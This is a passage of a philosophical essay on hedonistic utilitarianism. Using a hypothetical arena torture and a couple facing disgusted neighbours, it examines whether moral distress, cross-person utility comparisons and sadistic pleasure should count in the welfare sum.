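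Williams applied the same reasoning to the person who acts. In one of his examples, Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth. If shooting is right before we count Jim's feelings, then any misery he suffers from thinking he did wrong cannot make it wrong.

This rule would protect the minority and the couple, but it would ruin the bystander defence. Suppose for now that all the distress at the games is belief-dependent, meaning that people feel it only because they think the games are wrong. Without that distress, the games with 600 sadists score +200, so by utilitarian standards the bystanders are mistaken and their distress counts for nothing. With only 400 sadists, the games score −200 without it, so the bystanders are right and their distress lowers the total to −500. On Williams's rule, belief-dependent distress counts only when the total is already negative without it, so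 it can never turn a positive total negative, as the bystander defence requires.

A hedonist probably can't accept the rule. A man who isn't afraid of spiders, and who would ignore the fear if he had it, still has a reason not to put one in his sister's bed if she is afraid of them. Williams admits that counting irrational feelings for as long as they exist is "without doubt classical utilitarian doctrine", but he argues that the doctrine leads to results few utilitarians want.

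Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, is less hopeful than Williams that a utilitarian can set such feelings aside. He describes a majority that regards certain religious or sexual practices as an abomination. Keeping the practices private does not help, because the mere thought of them arouses people to anger and hatred. A wall around the arena would spare bystanders who never learned of the games, but the neighbours already know what the two men do in private. Rawls sees no sure way to exclude the majority's attitudes as irrational, even if nothing in morality supports them. So a utilitarian may have to approve harsh measures against practices that cause no social injury, unless he can show that freedom brings more satisfaction in the long run. Rawls says this argument "may or may not be successful".

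The problem does not arise in Rawls's own theory. Principles of justice are those that people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society, and convictions with no basis in those principles have "no weight to begin with", so nobody has to show that the couple's happiness outweighs the neighbours' disgust. But Rawls can say this because he settles what is just before asking which satisfactions count, whereas a hedonistic utilitarian has to add up the satisfactions before deciding what is just.

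### Stephen uses Bentham against Mill

The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen accepted the kind of conclusion that other utilitarians find embarrassing. He attacked Mill's *On Liberty* from the standpoint of the older utilitarianism, and complained in a letter that Mill was "a deserter from the proper principles of rigidity and ferocity". As Ten recounts, Stephen thought some acts so wicked that society should prevent them as far as possible, at any cost to the offender, even when society does not need to protect itself. He also thought it healthy to hate criminals and to gratify that hatred by punishing them, and supported this view by citing Bentham on the pleasures of malevolence.

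Ten reconstructs this as a utilitarian argument, which we can illustrate with the figures for the couple. If a court separates and punishes the two men, it spares each of the 300 neighbours 1 unit of disgust. Suppose each neighbour also gets half a unit of pleasure from seeing the men suffer. The neighbours then gain 450 units in total, so punishing the men scores higher than leaving them alone as long as the men lose less than 450 units, including the 100 they lose by being apart.

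In the arena, bystanders' distress and malicious pleasure count on opposite sides because different people feel them, whereas in Stephen's argument the same people feel both, and both count in favour of punishment. Bentham believed that the pleasure of seeing a criminal punished never equals the criminal's pain. Even if he was right, the total could still favour punishment in Stephen's argument, because relief from disgust is added to the pleasure.

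Stephen had only the grosser vices in mind, and he required an overwhelming majority against them. Ten suggests that these limits may mark where the calculation begins to favour punishment. The limits would not protect the two men in a nearly unanimous town.

### Mill's "no parity"

Mill imagined a country where a Muslim majority forbids everyone to eat pork. He accepted that the majority finds the practice "really revolting" and sincerely believes that God abhors it. He thought the only tenable objection to the ban was that the public has no business interfering with people's personal tastes and "self-regarding" concerns. By self-regarding conduct he meant, roughly, conduct that does not harm others, though they may dislike it or think it wrong. Anyone who objects to this ban but would ban whatever revolts their own majority is using what Mill called "the logic of persecutors", who think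 they may persecute others because they are right.

Mill also considered a religious bigot who, when accused of disregarding other people's religious feelings, replies that they disregard his by persisting in worship he finds abominable. Mill answered that there is "no parity" between a man's attachment to his own opinion and another man's offence at his holding it, just as there is none between an owner's desire to keep his purse and a thief's desire to take it.

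A utilitarian can agree that people usually care more about their own religion than about their neighbours'. But this is only a difference in how strongly they feel, and enough bigots would outweigh it. The comparison with a thief taking a purse doesn't help him either. The thief may enjoy the money as much as the owner would have, and a hedonist counts the enjoyment of both. He objects to theft because it makes people poorer, frightened and less willing to work, and he weighs these losses against the thief's pleasure.

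Ten distinguishes two views that are easy to confuse. The first is that offending people harms them slightly, but the value of freedom always outweighs the harm. The second is that offending people does not harm them at all, so there is nothing to weigh. Ten attributes the second view to Mill, who held that people should be free to do what does not harm others, "even though they should think our conduct foolish, perverse, or wrong". The first view is compatible with utilitarianism if the facts support it, but Ten thinks the second is not.

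Jacobson (2008), in *Utilitarianism without Consequentialism*, argues that Mill could hold the second view and still be a utilitarian. On his reading, Mill thought happiness was the only ultimate good and everyone's happiness was equally valuable. But Mill thought an act was wrong only if it would be fitting for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent it, not whenever some alternative would produce more happiness. Self-regarding conduct may hurt other people's feelings, and even damage their interests, without being wrong, because society recognises no right to be free from that kind of suffering. On this view, the neighbours' disgust makes the world a little worse but doesn't make the two men's conduct wrong.

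This position is attractive, and Jacobson finds good support for it in Mill's text. But if an act with a worse total need not be wrong, the defender cannot condemn the torture merely by pointing to a total of −100.

Other interpreters defend Mill by appealing to rules. Riley (1998), in *Mill on Liberty*, argues that people will be happiest overall if they commit to a code that includes an absolute right to liberty in self-regarding matters. Against a similar argument by Rolf Sartorius, Ten points out that the utilitarian must still consider the distress of offended people when deciding whether such a code is best. The same objection applies to Hare's two levels of moral thinking, on which everyday principles can ignore what a fuller calculation would include.

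Mill gave a further argument that a utilitarian can readily use, which Gerald Gaus sets out in *Mill's On Liberty*, a collection edited by Ten (2009). Mill thought that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it probably does so wrongly, because people are fairly good at judging how an act affects their own interests but tend to follow their own preferences when they judge other people's private lives. This is a good reason to distrust what the 300 neighbours think of the couple. But the utilitarian sum counts their disgust as pain, which can be just as intense when the opinion behind it is mistaken.

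Mill's remark about parity also suggests a much shorter argument against torture. If a man's opinions are his own concern in the way his purse is, then presumably his body is too, and there is no parity between his wish not to be mauled by lions and the crowd's wish to watch. This removes both the sadists' pleasure and the bystanders' offence from the sum, leaving only the victim's −1,000. However, the argument assumes that the purse and the body are *his*, which cannot be established just by adding up feelings.

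Waldron (1987), in *Mill and the value of moral distress*, concludes that Mill not only denied that moral distress is a harm but must have regarded it as a positive good. Mill believed that societies progress when people confront each other's opinions and lose their complacency, which causes such distress. Waldron adds that valuing this distress conflicts with Mill's utilitarianism only if we understand his utilitarianism in a crudely hedonistic way.

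A hedonist can count the benefits if the neighbours eventually become more tolerant and happier, but he must still subtract the disgust they feel in the meantime. Waldron's argument would not help the victim in the arena either. If the horror of the 300 bystanders were a good, it would be added to the crowd's enjoyment, and the games would score more than +200. Mill would surely reply that he welcomed the shock of meeting unfamiliar opinions and ways of life, not the horror of watching a man being killed. But then we have to know whether the conduct is acceptable before we can tell whether the distress it causes is a gain or a loss.

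### Calculating before anyone has a moral opinion

The philosopher Richard Wollheim tried to show that a consistent utilitarian would reach Mill's conclusion. He defined self-regarding acts as those that affect only the agent, or affect other people "solely insofar as they believe such actions to be right or wrong". He gave two arguments for ignoring the pain that such beliefs cause, and Ten examines both.

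According to Wollheim, Mill holds that a moral belief is only a preference if the person who holds it cannot support it by pointing to an act's consequences, and that preferences concern one's own conduct. So a man who is distressed by other people's homosexuality, but can point to no harm in it, has only a preference about how he himself should live. Other people's conduct cannot violate that preference, so he is mistaken about what is distressing him. Wollheim suggests that the real cause may be his own desires and his fear of them.

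This argument would help those who want to include bystanders' distress in the sum. A woman horrified by torture can point to its consequences for the victim, so her distress would count and the homophobe's would not. But Ten shows that the argument fails. People have preferences about what others do as well as about what they do themselves. Mill said so, and gave the example of our dislike of a person who offends our senses by smoking tobacco. The couple can still cause the neighbour pain even if he has no good reason to dislike them.

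Wollheim's other, more important argument is that utilitarians must add up pleasures and pains as if in a world where nobody has yet adopted any moral attitudes. Otherwise, an act could become wrong simply because enough people felt strongly that it was, which he thought absurd. In such a world, nobody would suffer from thinking the couple wicked, so there would be no utilitarian reason to call the men's conduct wrong unless they harmed themselves.

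Wollheim added that people who think such conduct wrong are therefore mistaken, and that Mill may have ignored their pain because it rests on a false belief. Ten replies that false beliefs can cause pains that a utilitarian must count. If someone lives in terror because he wrongly believes a murderer is after him, his terror is as bad as if the belief were true. Ten also thinks Wollheim did not need this step, because the absurdity, if it is real, is reason enough to leave out all distress that depends on a belief about the act's morality.

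But the belief that an act is wrong can help make it wrong by causing distress. Telling jokes at a funeral is wrong partly because it distresses the mourners, and it may distress them only because they think it disrespectful. The pain their belief causes them gives the joker a reason to keep quiet. It still seems absurd that such pain could be the *whole* of what is wrong with an act, or that it could decide whether someone may torture a man.

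Wollheim also leaves unclear how much he wants to exclude. Ten imagines Sabbatarians, who believe that Sunday entertainments are wrong, and supposes that some of them become physically ill with distress when the authorities license such entertainments. Their illness depends on their moral belief, but it is harder to ignore than indignation. One could blame the illness on their unusual sensitivity instead of the entertainments. Ten accepts this explanation but points out that a ban might still prevent the illness. A utilitarian who opposes the ban therefore has to show that some other remedy is better or that the ban would do too much harm. He can probably show this if only a few people fall ill.

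### Where the circle lies

One objection to the bystander defence is that it is circular, because it relies on distress that people feel only if they already think the torture is wrong. Wollheim's worry is a general form of this objection.

In an extreme case, there are 600 sadists, and the 300 bystanders are all convinced hedonistic utilitarians who are distressed by the games only if they believe the games are worse than doing nothing. If they all believe this, their distress brings the total to −100, which makes their belief true. If they all believe instead that the games are better, they feel no distress and the total is +200, so that belief is true as well. The facts about the sadists and the victim therefore don't determine whether the games are better or worse than doing nothing.

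The same thing happens with any number of sadists between 500 and 650. Whatever the bystanders believe, the games score below zero with fewer than 500 sadists and above zero with more than 650. Within that range, the bystanders might try to choose between the two beliefs by asking which would be better to have. On utilitarian grounds, they should adopt the belief that makes total welfare 300 units higher, and so learn not to mind the torture.

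Ten objects to Wollheim that most real bystanders are not utilitarians. A Christian who thinks torture is wrong whatever its consequences is horrified before any utilitarian calculation begins, so the utilitarian has to count her distress like any other pain. Only a utilitarian would be irrational to suffer over an act whose only harm comes from his own belief that it is wrong. Ten concludes that, by the utilitarian's standard, even self-regarding conduct can be wrong if it distresses enough people who are not utilitarians.

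This removes the circularity, and a hedonist should probably accept it. Hedonism counts every pain as bad, including the pains of people who hold the wrong moral theory. Williams's rule excludes those pains, so it needs a justification from outside hedonism.

Breaking the circle in this way creates two problems, though. The couple's neighbours are not utilitarians either, so their disgust counts in full. And the defender of the arena sum has to depend on bystanders who reject his theory. If he converted them all, they would be in the same position as the 300 utilitarians, and nothing would determine whether they should be horrified.

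### Judging the act and judging the ban

Ten has a second reply, which he thinks works even if Wollheim is right that we should ignore belief-dependent distress when judging an act. Banning or punishing an act is a separate act with its own consequences. The neighbours' distress depends on their belief that the couple's conduct is wrong, but not on any belief about a ban, so a utilitarian must count it when deciding whether to impose one.

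In the worked example, the two men's life together scores +100 when we ignore the neighbours, so they do nothing wrong by living together. But a ban that they obeyed would deprive them of those 100 units and spare the neighbours 300, for a total of +200, so the magistrate would be right to impose it. By Wollheim's own principle, he would also have to ignore anyone who was upset because they thought the ban unjust, since their distress depends on a moral attitude to the ban he is judging. If 500 people elsewhere each lost 1 unit in this way, counting them would bring the total down to −300.

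Under the same distinction, the bystanders' distress counts again in the case against torture. Holding the games scores +200 if we ignore that distress. A ban would deprive the sadists of 1,200 units but spare the victim 1,000 and the bystanders 300, so it scores +100. The organisers are therefore right to hold the games, and the magistrate is right to ban them. This conflict may seem tolerable between different people, but an emperor who both stages the games and makes the laws would be right to do both.

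A utilitarian should find that very odd, because cancelling the games and banning them have the same outcome. This suggests that he cannot ignore the distress at one stage and count it at the other. If he counts it at both, strong moral feeling can make harmless conduct wrong, but if he counts it at neither, the bystanders' moral horror adds nothing to the case for protecting the victim.

A defender of the utilitarian sum could try to avoid this problem by counting moral distress only when it is about harmful conduct. If "harmful" means that the act does more harm than good before we count the distress, this is much the same as Williams's rule, and the distress counts only when the defender doesn't need it to condemn the act. If "harmful" means that the act hurts somebody who has not agreed to it, then vaccinating a screaming toddler is harmful, and the sum must include the horror of neighbours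 who think vaccination is a sin.

### Sympathy and revulsion

Without belief-dependent distress, the bystander defence has to rely on feelings that don't depend on moral beliefs. Someone may wince at a man's screams because she feels for him, or retch at the sight of his wounds, without first deciding whether anyone is doing wrong. An onlooker at an operation without anaesthetic might have both reactions while thinking the surgeon was entirely justified.

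Nobody knows how much of D would remain. The defence fails if more than a third of the distress depends on moral belief, because the total for the games then rises above zero. Suppose that each bystander's unit of distress consists of 0.4 sympathy, 0.2 immediate revulsion and 0.4 belief-dependent distress. In the couple's case there is no victim for the neighbours to sympathise with, so suppose that half of each neighbour's unit is immediate revulsion and half depends on moral belief.

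| Distress that counts | The games | The couple |
|---|---:|---:|
| All of it | −100 | −200 |
| Sympathy and revulsion | +20 | −50 |
| Sympathy only | +80 | +100 |
| None | +200 | +100 |

The defender wants a negative total for the games and a positive one for the couple. None of these rules gives him both with the figures used here, but those figures are invented. If sympathy made up more than two-thirds of each bystander's distress at the games, counting only sympathy would give him both totals.

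Revulsion is the less promising replacement, because people feel it at harmless things as readily as at torture. The Muslims in Mill's example were revolted by pork, and many of the citizens in Williams's example might recoil from the minority without any theory about it. Wollheim accepted that a utilitarian must count immediate revulsion. Ten points out the odd result that a man's disgust at the couple counts if he can give no reason for it, but the utilitarian may ignore it if he has thought hard and can state a moral principle that condemns them.

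Sympathy is much better suited to the purpose. It responds to suffering, so it usually counts against torture and not against harmless lovers. It also avoids circularity, since the victim is in pain whether or not anyone thinks the torture is wrong. If the defence works at all, it works through sympathy. But a hedonist cannot count sympathy alone, because the neighbours' revulsion is also a pain. And if he excludes the sadists' pleasure, in the spirit of Ronald Dworkin's proposal to leave out preferences about what other people do or get, he has to exclude sympathy too. People also sympathise less with those they despise or know only from a newspaper. A Roman who hated Christians might feel no sympathy for a Christian in the arena, but a good deal for a friend who would be disappointed if the games were cancelled.

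## Whether the sum has a unit and a boundary

Once a utilitarian has decided which of the bystanders' feelings to count, he still needs a common unit to weigh them against the sadists' pleasure. The figures in the worked example (2 units for each sadist, 1 for each bystander and 1,000 for the victim) are invented. The more serious objection is that nobody could replace them with better ones, because there is no fact that would make any figures correct.

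A change of unit is enough to reverse the verdict. If a unit of a sadist's pleasure is really worth a quarter more than a unit of anyone else's pleasure or pain, S rises from 2 to 2.5 and the total becomes

W = 1,500 − 1,000 − 300 = +200

The total has gone from −100 to +200 only because we changed the rate at which we convert one group's feelings into another's, and nobody in the arena feels anything different.

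### What the numbers have to mean

Numbers can represent feelings in several ways, most of which don't allow this kind of adding. A ranking can show that a spectator prefers the arena to a chariot race, but not by how much. The Celsius scale shows how much warmer one day is than another, but 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10, because the zero is arbitrary. Lengths form a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so one plank can be twice as long as another.

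The hedonic sum requires that S, V and D can be added and compared as ratios, as lengths can. Writing 2 for a sadist's gain and 1,000 for the victim's loss means that the loss is 500 times as large as the gain. Each letter stands for a change in happiness, so zero means no change, and we don't need to know how happy anyone was to begin with. The sum does, however, require the same unit for everyone.

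Tännsjö (1998) points out in *Hedonistic Utilitarianism* that when an act ends lives, a utilitarian also has to know where pleasure stops and displeasure begins, and has to treat being dead as equal in value to that neutral point. Tännsjö hesitantly accepts this equivalence but admits that it is "nothing more robust than a mere stipulation". The location of the neutral point could matter a good deal in the arena. Say that the agony accounts for 300 of the victim's 1,000 units, and the other 700 are pleasures he would have had over 7,000 more days, at 0.1 units a day. If the neutral point is 0.05 units a day higher than we thought, his lost future is worth only 350, V falls to 650, and the total for the games is +250.

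Simmons (1986), in *The Quantification of 'Happiness' in Utilitarianism*, doubts that pleasure and pain belong on one scale, even for a single person. He thinks utilitarianism has two parts, one about pleasure and one about suffering, which we must weigh against each other when they conflict. On his view, we could perhaps add up the sadists' pleasures and separately add up the pains of the victim and the bystanders, but subtracting the second total from the first would not give a meaningful result.

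### What choices leave open

Economists usually learn how much people want things by watching what they choose, and choices between gambles are especially informative. If a sadist is indifferent between a chariot race for certain and a coin toss between the arena and nothing, then the arena is worth twice as much to him as the race. We can write 0 for nothing, 1 for the race and 2 for the arena. But we could also write 0, 1.25 and 2.5, which predict exactly the same choices. His choices between gambles can't show which set is right, yet the first set gives a total of −100 and the second gives +200.

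This is a general result. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, explains that even complete knowledge of a person's choices among gambles leaves us free to multiply all his numbers by any positive amount. The Victorian economist W. S. Jevons saw the difficulty before anyone had proved the theorem. One mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another, he wrote, and if it was more sensitive to everything in the same proportion, we would never find out. (Like offers of money, gambles also measure what people want and not how they feel.)

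The economist Lionel Robbins turned this into a famous objection. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (Robbins, 1932), he criticized the argument that, because an extra pound means less to a rich man than to a poor one, moving money from the rich to the poor increases total satisfaction. Robbins accepted that each of us values additional units of something less as we get more of it, but he denied that this shows anything about whether one person gets less from a pound than another does.

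Robbins argues that if we disagree about which of two things a man prefers, we can ask him or watch him choose. But if we disagree about whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than his neighbour gets from £2,000, asking them won't help, since each may claim to get more. Examining their blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". Robbins imagines a visitor from another civilisation who says that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an inferior caste. We might be indignant, but Robbins thinks we could not refute the visitor.

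The spectators could say the same about the man in the arena. If he is only a tenth as sensitive as the spectators and bystanders, V falls to 100 and the games score +800. Most of us would find this claim outrageous, but according to Robbins, our outrage would not be evidence against it.

Robbins accepted that people would go on making such comparisons. He was willing to assume, for convenience, that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, although he wrote that being told his neighbour was his equal in this respect "fills me with unutterable fury". But he objected to calling the assumption scientific. If he is right, a utilitarian has to make a value judgement before adding up feelings, which is awkward for anyone who hoped that the adding would be enough to settle moral questions.

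List agrees that the evidence does not determine how people's feelings compare, but argues that we can still compare them without being arbitrary. He likens the problem to translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that when a speaker of an unknown language says "Gavagai!" each time a rabbit appears, the evidence allows us to translate it as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit part". Translators manage by choosing the simpler scheme. Similarly, if two people behave alike in all observable ways, it is simpler to assume that they feel alike. The economist John Harsanyi, whom List quotes, called the alternative "a completely gratuitous hypothesis".

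This is a good answer to the visitor from the superior caste, at least if both castes laugh, wince and weep alike. It is less helpful in comparing a sadist's thrill with a bystander's horror, because these two people behave differently, and we identify the sadist by that difference.

List's other suggestion is to choose a benchmark and stipulate that it matters equally to everyone. Suppose we set the harm of a day without food at 2 units for everyone. If each sadist would skip at most one day's food to see the games, each bystander would skip half a day's to be spared the news, and the victim would go hungry on 500 separate days to escape the lions, we get the same figures as before: 2, 1 and 1,000. The numbers now have a meaning, and someone could collect them. But if hunger is a quarter worse for sadists than for other people, the total is +200 again, and a utilitarian who rules this out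 by stipulation concedes Robbins's point.

### Counting the smallest differences people notice

A hedonist would prefer a unit that comes from feelings themselves. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. To measure a spectator's gain, we would count, moment by moment, the noticeable steps between how he would have felt otherwise and how he feels in the arena. We would then treat each step as equal to anyone else's. According to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Ng, 2024), Edgeworth regarded this equality as "a first principle incapable of proof".

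Ng thinks he can derive it from something more basic. His main premise is that an outcome is better if at least half the population noticeably prefer it and nobody in the other half is noticeably worse off. He infers that if we make half the people better off and half worse off, by just too little to notice, the total stays the same. Suppose we do this twice with four people, A, B, C and D. The first time, A and B gain while C and D lose. The second time, A and C gain while B and D lose. A has now gained two of these small amounts, D has lost two, and B and C are back where they started. Since the total never changed, one person's gain must count exactly as much as another's equal loss.

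The derivation assumes that a noticeable gain always outweighs a loss too small to notice, whoever has them. This is close to what Ng wanted to prove, so someone who doubts the conclusion will probably doubt the premise too.

Tännsjö would also have to reject the premise, although he defends Edgeworth's general approach. He thinks changes that we don't notice can still make us better or worse off. Ng's own example helps to show why. Someone may be unable to taste the difference between 2 spoons of sugar in his coffee and 1.95, or between 1.95 and 1.9, and still prefer 2 to 1.9. If only noticeable differences mattered, neither small change would make him worse off, but the two together would. Tännsjö therefore takes the smallest of these unnoticed changes as his unit. Since a noticeable change can contain varying numbers of these units, one person might lose four without noticing while another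 notices a gain of two.

Tännsjö's unit can reverse the verdict on the games. Say that the figures 2, 1 and 1,000 count noticeable steps, and that each step contains five hidden stages for a sadist but only four for anyone else. In Tännsjö's units,

W = 6,000 − 4,000 − 1,200 = +800

so the games are better than doing nothing, whereas on Edgeworth's count they score −100. Tännsjö does have a reason for preferring his own unit, which is that it would be unfair to give someone less weight for being a poor judge of how he feels. But he says plainly that the choice rests on a normative assumption and not on observation alone.

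Tännsjö also accepts that people with a richer sensibility count for more, and he doesn't see why a hedonist should mind. In the arena, this would give extra weight to spectators with a refined taste for cruelty. He even accepts that it could be right to torture one person so that an enormous number of very happy people each feel better for a moment, by an amount they don't notice. A large enough crowd could then justify the games even if no spectator noticed the added pleasure.

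### Imagining every seat in the arena

Most of us compare people's feelings without counting anything. Richard Jeffrey's *Remarks on interpersonal utility theory* (1974) begins with two children who want different soups for lunch. Adam loves clam chowder and finds tomatoes repulsive, while Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and indifferent to chowder. Few parents would need a theory to choose the chowder.

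On Harsanyi's account, we do this by imagining ourselves in each person's position, with that person's tastes as well as his circumstances. To judge impartially, we then ask what we would choose if we had an equal chance of being any of the people involved. At the figures given in the original example, someone with an equal chance of being any of the 901 people would lose about a ninth of a unit on average from the games, and so would choose to cancel them.

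This is an appealing way to think about fairness, but it needs the exchange rate we were looking for. A kind person who imagines sitting among the sadists will feel sick, so she has to imagine enjoying the spectacle as they do. To get that right, she must already know how intense their enjoyment is compared with her own feelings. If she puts their enjoyment at 2.5 units instead of 2, she should expect to gain two-ninths of a unit and choose to hold the games. Another judge may disagree, and it is hard to see how either could show the other had imagined it wrongly.

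Daniel Hausman makes a similar objection to the view that well-being consists in getting what one prefers. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Hausman, 1995), he argues that psychology may explain how people come to have their preferences, but it doesn't provide a common measure of how well two people's preferences are satisfied. A hedonist is slightly better placed because he thinks there is a feeling to imagine, though he still has to imagine its size correctly.

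### Giving everyone a scale from 0 to 1

One way to avoid judging anyone's sensitivity is to give everybody a scale of the same length. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, describes a method that stretches or shrinks each person's utilities so that his worst outcome scores 0 and his best scores 1, then adds them up. Nobody can gain weight by claiming to feel everything ten times as strongly. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens proved in 1999 that only this rule satisfies a particular set of conditions on how a society should combine its members' preferences.

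In the arena, though, the results are terrible. If the only options are to hold the games or cancel them, every person's preferred option scores 1 and the other scores 0:

| | Number of people | Hold the games | Cancel the games |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sadists | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Victim | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bystanders | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Total | 901 | 600 | 301 |

With two options, the sum has become a majority vote in which the victim counts no more than one bystander, however much he suffers. If the organisers replaced the lions with a mild insult that he still minded, the totals would be the same. The games now win if there are at least 302 sadists, whereas the original sum required 651.

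A third option can reverse this result even if nobody would ever choose it. Imagine that the organisers could also throw all 901 people to the lions. Each sadist's suffering from being mauled would be 500 times his enjoyment of watching, and each bystander's would be 1,000 times the distress of hearing about the games. Each of their scales must now stretch to include being mauled, so a sadist's gain from the original games shrinks to about 0.002 and a bystander's loss to 0.001, while the victim still loses 1. The games now score about 0.1 less than cancelling them. The organisers should therefore cancel the games because they could have done something much worse, which is a strange reason.

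Hausman's version of the rule avoids this by using everything a person has ever conceived of, not just the options at hand. He argues that anyone who thinks well-being is only the satisfaction of preferences has to accept the rule. If two people are each at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preference satisfied, so neither can be worse off than the other. But he thinks the rule conflicts so badly with our ordinary judgements about who is better off that we should give up that theory of well-being.

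One of his worries is that a person's score depends on what that person can imagine. Suppose that on these longest scales the lions take the victim from 0.5 to 0, each sadist gains 0.001, each bystander loses 0.0005, and the total is −0.05, which condemns the games. Now suppose the victim, a Christian, conceives of a hell so terrible that it doubles the length of his scale. This halves the weight of his agony in the sum, so the lions lower his score by only 0.25 and the total rises to +0.2.

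A hedonist has a simpler reason to reject the rule. Two people may each be in the worst state they can reach, and one may still be in far more pain. A reader of a forum summary of Hausman's article made the point with a bacterium, whose journey from its worst state to its best would apparently count as much as a human being's. (Another reader replied that this follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally.)

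But Hausman's argument might rule out too many theories. Weintraub (1996), in a critical note on his article, rejects his case for the 0-to-1 rule. She adds that if we had to abandon every theory of well-being that does not allow ethically acceptable comparisons between people, we might also lose other plausible theories. Hedonism may be one of them, given how much its defenders have to stipulate.

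### Whose feelings go into the sum

Besides a unit, the sum needs a list of the people and animals whose feelings it includes. If the 300 bystanders hear about the games only afterwards, counting only those who were in the stadium changes the total from −100 to +200, so someone free to draw the boundary anywhere could also choose the verdict.

Utilitarianism doesn't leave him this choice. Tännsjö's version adds up the changes for every sentient being that the act affects, so foreigners, slaves and animals all count. The lions count as well. If two hungry lions each gain 60 units from their meal, the total rises from −100 to +20. The organisers could of course feed them something else, but the comparison here is with doing nothing. A hedonist can't leave the lions out just because they are lions, since he values pleasure wherever it occurs. (Under the 0-to-1 rule with two options, each lion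 would have as much say as the man it was eating.)

The sum must also include people who learn of the games later, however much later. With 651 sadists the total is +2. If 3,000 people eventually read about the victim and each is saddened by a thousandth of a unit, the total falls to −1. Whether the games were better than doing nothing may therefore depend on whether a manuscript describing them survives a fire centuries later. This would not embarrass Tännsjö, because he offers utilitarianism as an account of what makes acts right, not as a method for making decisions, and he accepts that we can never know whether a particular act is right.

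Counting the feelings of later readers doesn't always weigh against harming the victim. If he becomes a martyr, worshippers may draw comfort from his story for a thousand years. Their comfort isn't malicious, and if they would not have found as much elsewhere, it counts in favour of killing him.

Counting everyone removes one kind of arbitrariness, because the theorist no longer decides whose feelings matter. The verdict still depends on how many people enjoy the games and how many are distressed by them, so hiding the games could improve the total. A utilitarian can fairly reply that these are facts about the world, which he didn't choose. But the victim objected that his protection depended on how many people were counted, and that remains true even when the list is drawn up fairly.

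### What a rough scale can settle

Utilitarians' best reply to the charge that their numbers are made up is that a quantity can be real even if we know it only roughly. Ng asks you to compare three things: your present situation, the same situation plus a bite from a harmless ant, and being thrown into boiling water. He expects most people to agree that your preference for the bite over the water is at least a hundred times as strong as Ng's own preference for no bite over a bite. This comparison of two people's feelings seems safe even though nobody can say whether the true figure is a thousand or a million. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, models this kind of knowledge mathematically with a ranking that can leave some pairs of states uncompared.

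To apply the idea to the arena, suppose each figure could be wrong by up to a factor of two. A sadist's gain then lies between 1 and 4 units, a bystander's loss between half a unit and 2, and the victim's loss between 500 and 2,000. With 300 bystanders and no more than 162 sadists, the total is negative whichever figures we choose within these ranges. So a utilitarian doesn't need exact measurements to condemn torture for the amusement of one person or a small party. Robbins could still say that the limits are a value judgement, but only someone with very odd values would reject them in the case of a single torturer.

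With between 163 and 2,600 sadists, the answer depends on which permitted figures we use. The original example has 600, so on these assumptions we can't tell whether the bystanders' distress is enough to make the games worse than doing nothing. Above 2,600, every permitted set of figures makes the games better than doing nothing, and the Colosseum held tens of thousands of people. If the numbers are imprecise but not arbitrary, we can therefore conclude with some confidence that the sum is against torture before a small crowd, and with equal confidence that it favors torture before a large one.

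Utilitarians can also point out that their rivals compare different people's harms. Voorhoeve has to judge whether one person's claim is close enough in strength to another's, and Scanlon has to judge that Jones's electric shocks are worse than missing part of a football match. Anyone who gives priority to extreme suffering has to say which suffering is extreme. If Robbins's objection showed that all comparisons between people were worthless, it would count against these theories too.

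But they need much less precision. If each football fan minded the interruption twice as much as Scanlon supposed, Jones's agony would still be far worse than any one fan's disappointment, and Scanlon would still tell us to rescue him. In the hedonic sum, though, small errors about each spectator add up across the crowd.

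## Leaving malicious and other outward-looking preferences out of the sum

Small errors about each spectator's enjoyment add up only if the enjoyment counts. A utilitarian who leaves it out of the sum gets

W = −V − mD

which is −1,300 in the worked example, whether 600 sadists attend or 60,000. This answers both the verdict objection and the counting objection, but the utilitarian needs a reason for leaving out this one term, preferably a reason that utilitarianism itself supplies.

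### Harsanyi's limit on goodwill

John Harsanyi offered a reason in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). He was a preference utilitarian, so he added up how far people get what they want rather than how much pleasure they feel. He thought hedonism relied on an outdated psychology. Someone who gives a friend a present, for instance, mainly wants to please the friend, and his own enjoyment is at most a secondary aim.

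Harsanyi first replaced each person's actual preferences with the "true" preferences that person would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and was in a fit state to choose. This would correct the preference of a Roman who wants a ticket because he mistakenly expects a chariot race, but not that of a sadist who knows what he will see. Harsanyi accepted that antisocial preferences, which he listed as "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", may well be true preferences in this sense, so he excluded them in a separate step.

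He argued that our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and sympathy. Goodwill towards one person, however strong, cannot oblige us to help him hurt somebody else out of sheer malice. The sadist is still a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality", and the hostile part of him has no claim to be counted.

This avoids the problem Scarre could not solve, which was to show that sadists do not really gain from their pleasures. Harsanyi can agree with Law that the sadist who watches the torture is better off than the one who walks past. He only has to deny that this gain gives anyone a reason to hold the games. His rule also leads to a better result in the guard's case. The sadist's 2 units no longer count, so the guard must turn him away and spare the victim the extra unit of pain.

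Giving malicious pleasure no weight is different from counting it as bad. In Chappell's example, switching off the sadists' pleasure centres would leave Harsanyi's total unchanged at −1,300. Anyone who thinks that switching them off would be good needs a rule that subtracts the pleasure from the total.

The appeal to goodwill also works best when satisfying the sadist means hurting someone. Smart's deluded sadist has no victims, and goodwill towards him seems to be a reason to leave him happy. The same is true when organisers fool everyone with actors and a make-up artist. The full sum gives the fake show +900. Without the sadists' pleasure, only the bystanders' horror remains, so the show scores −300 and cancelling it would be better. Perhaps that is the right result, but Harsanyi's argument about helping one person to hurt another does not explain why.

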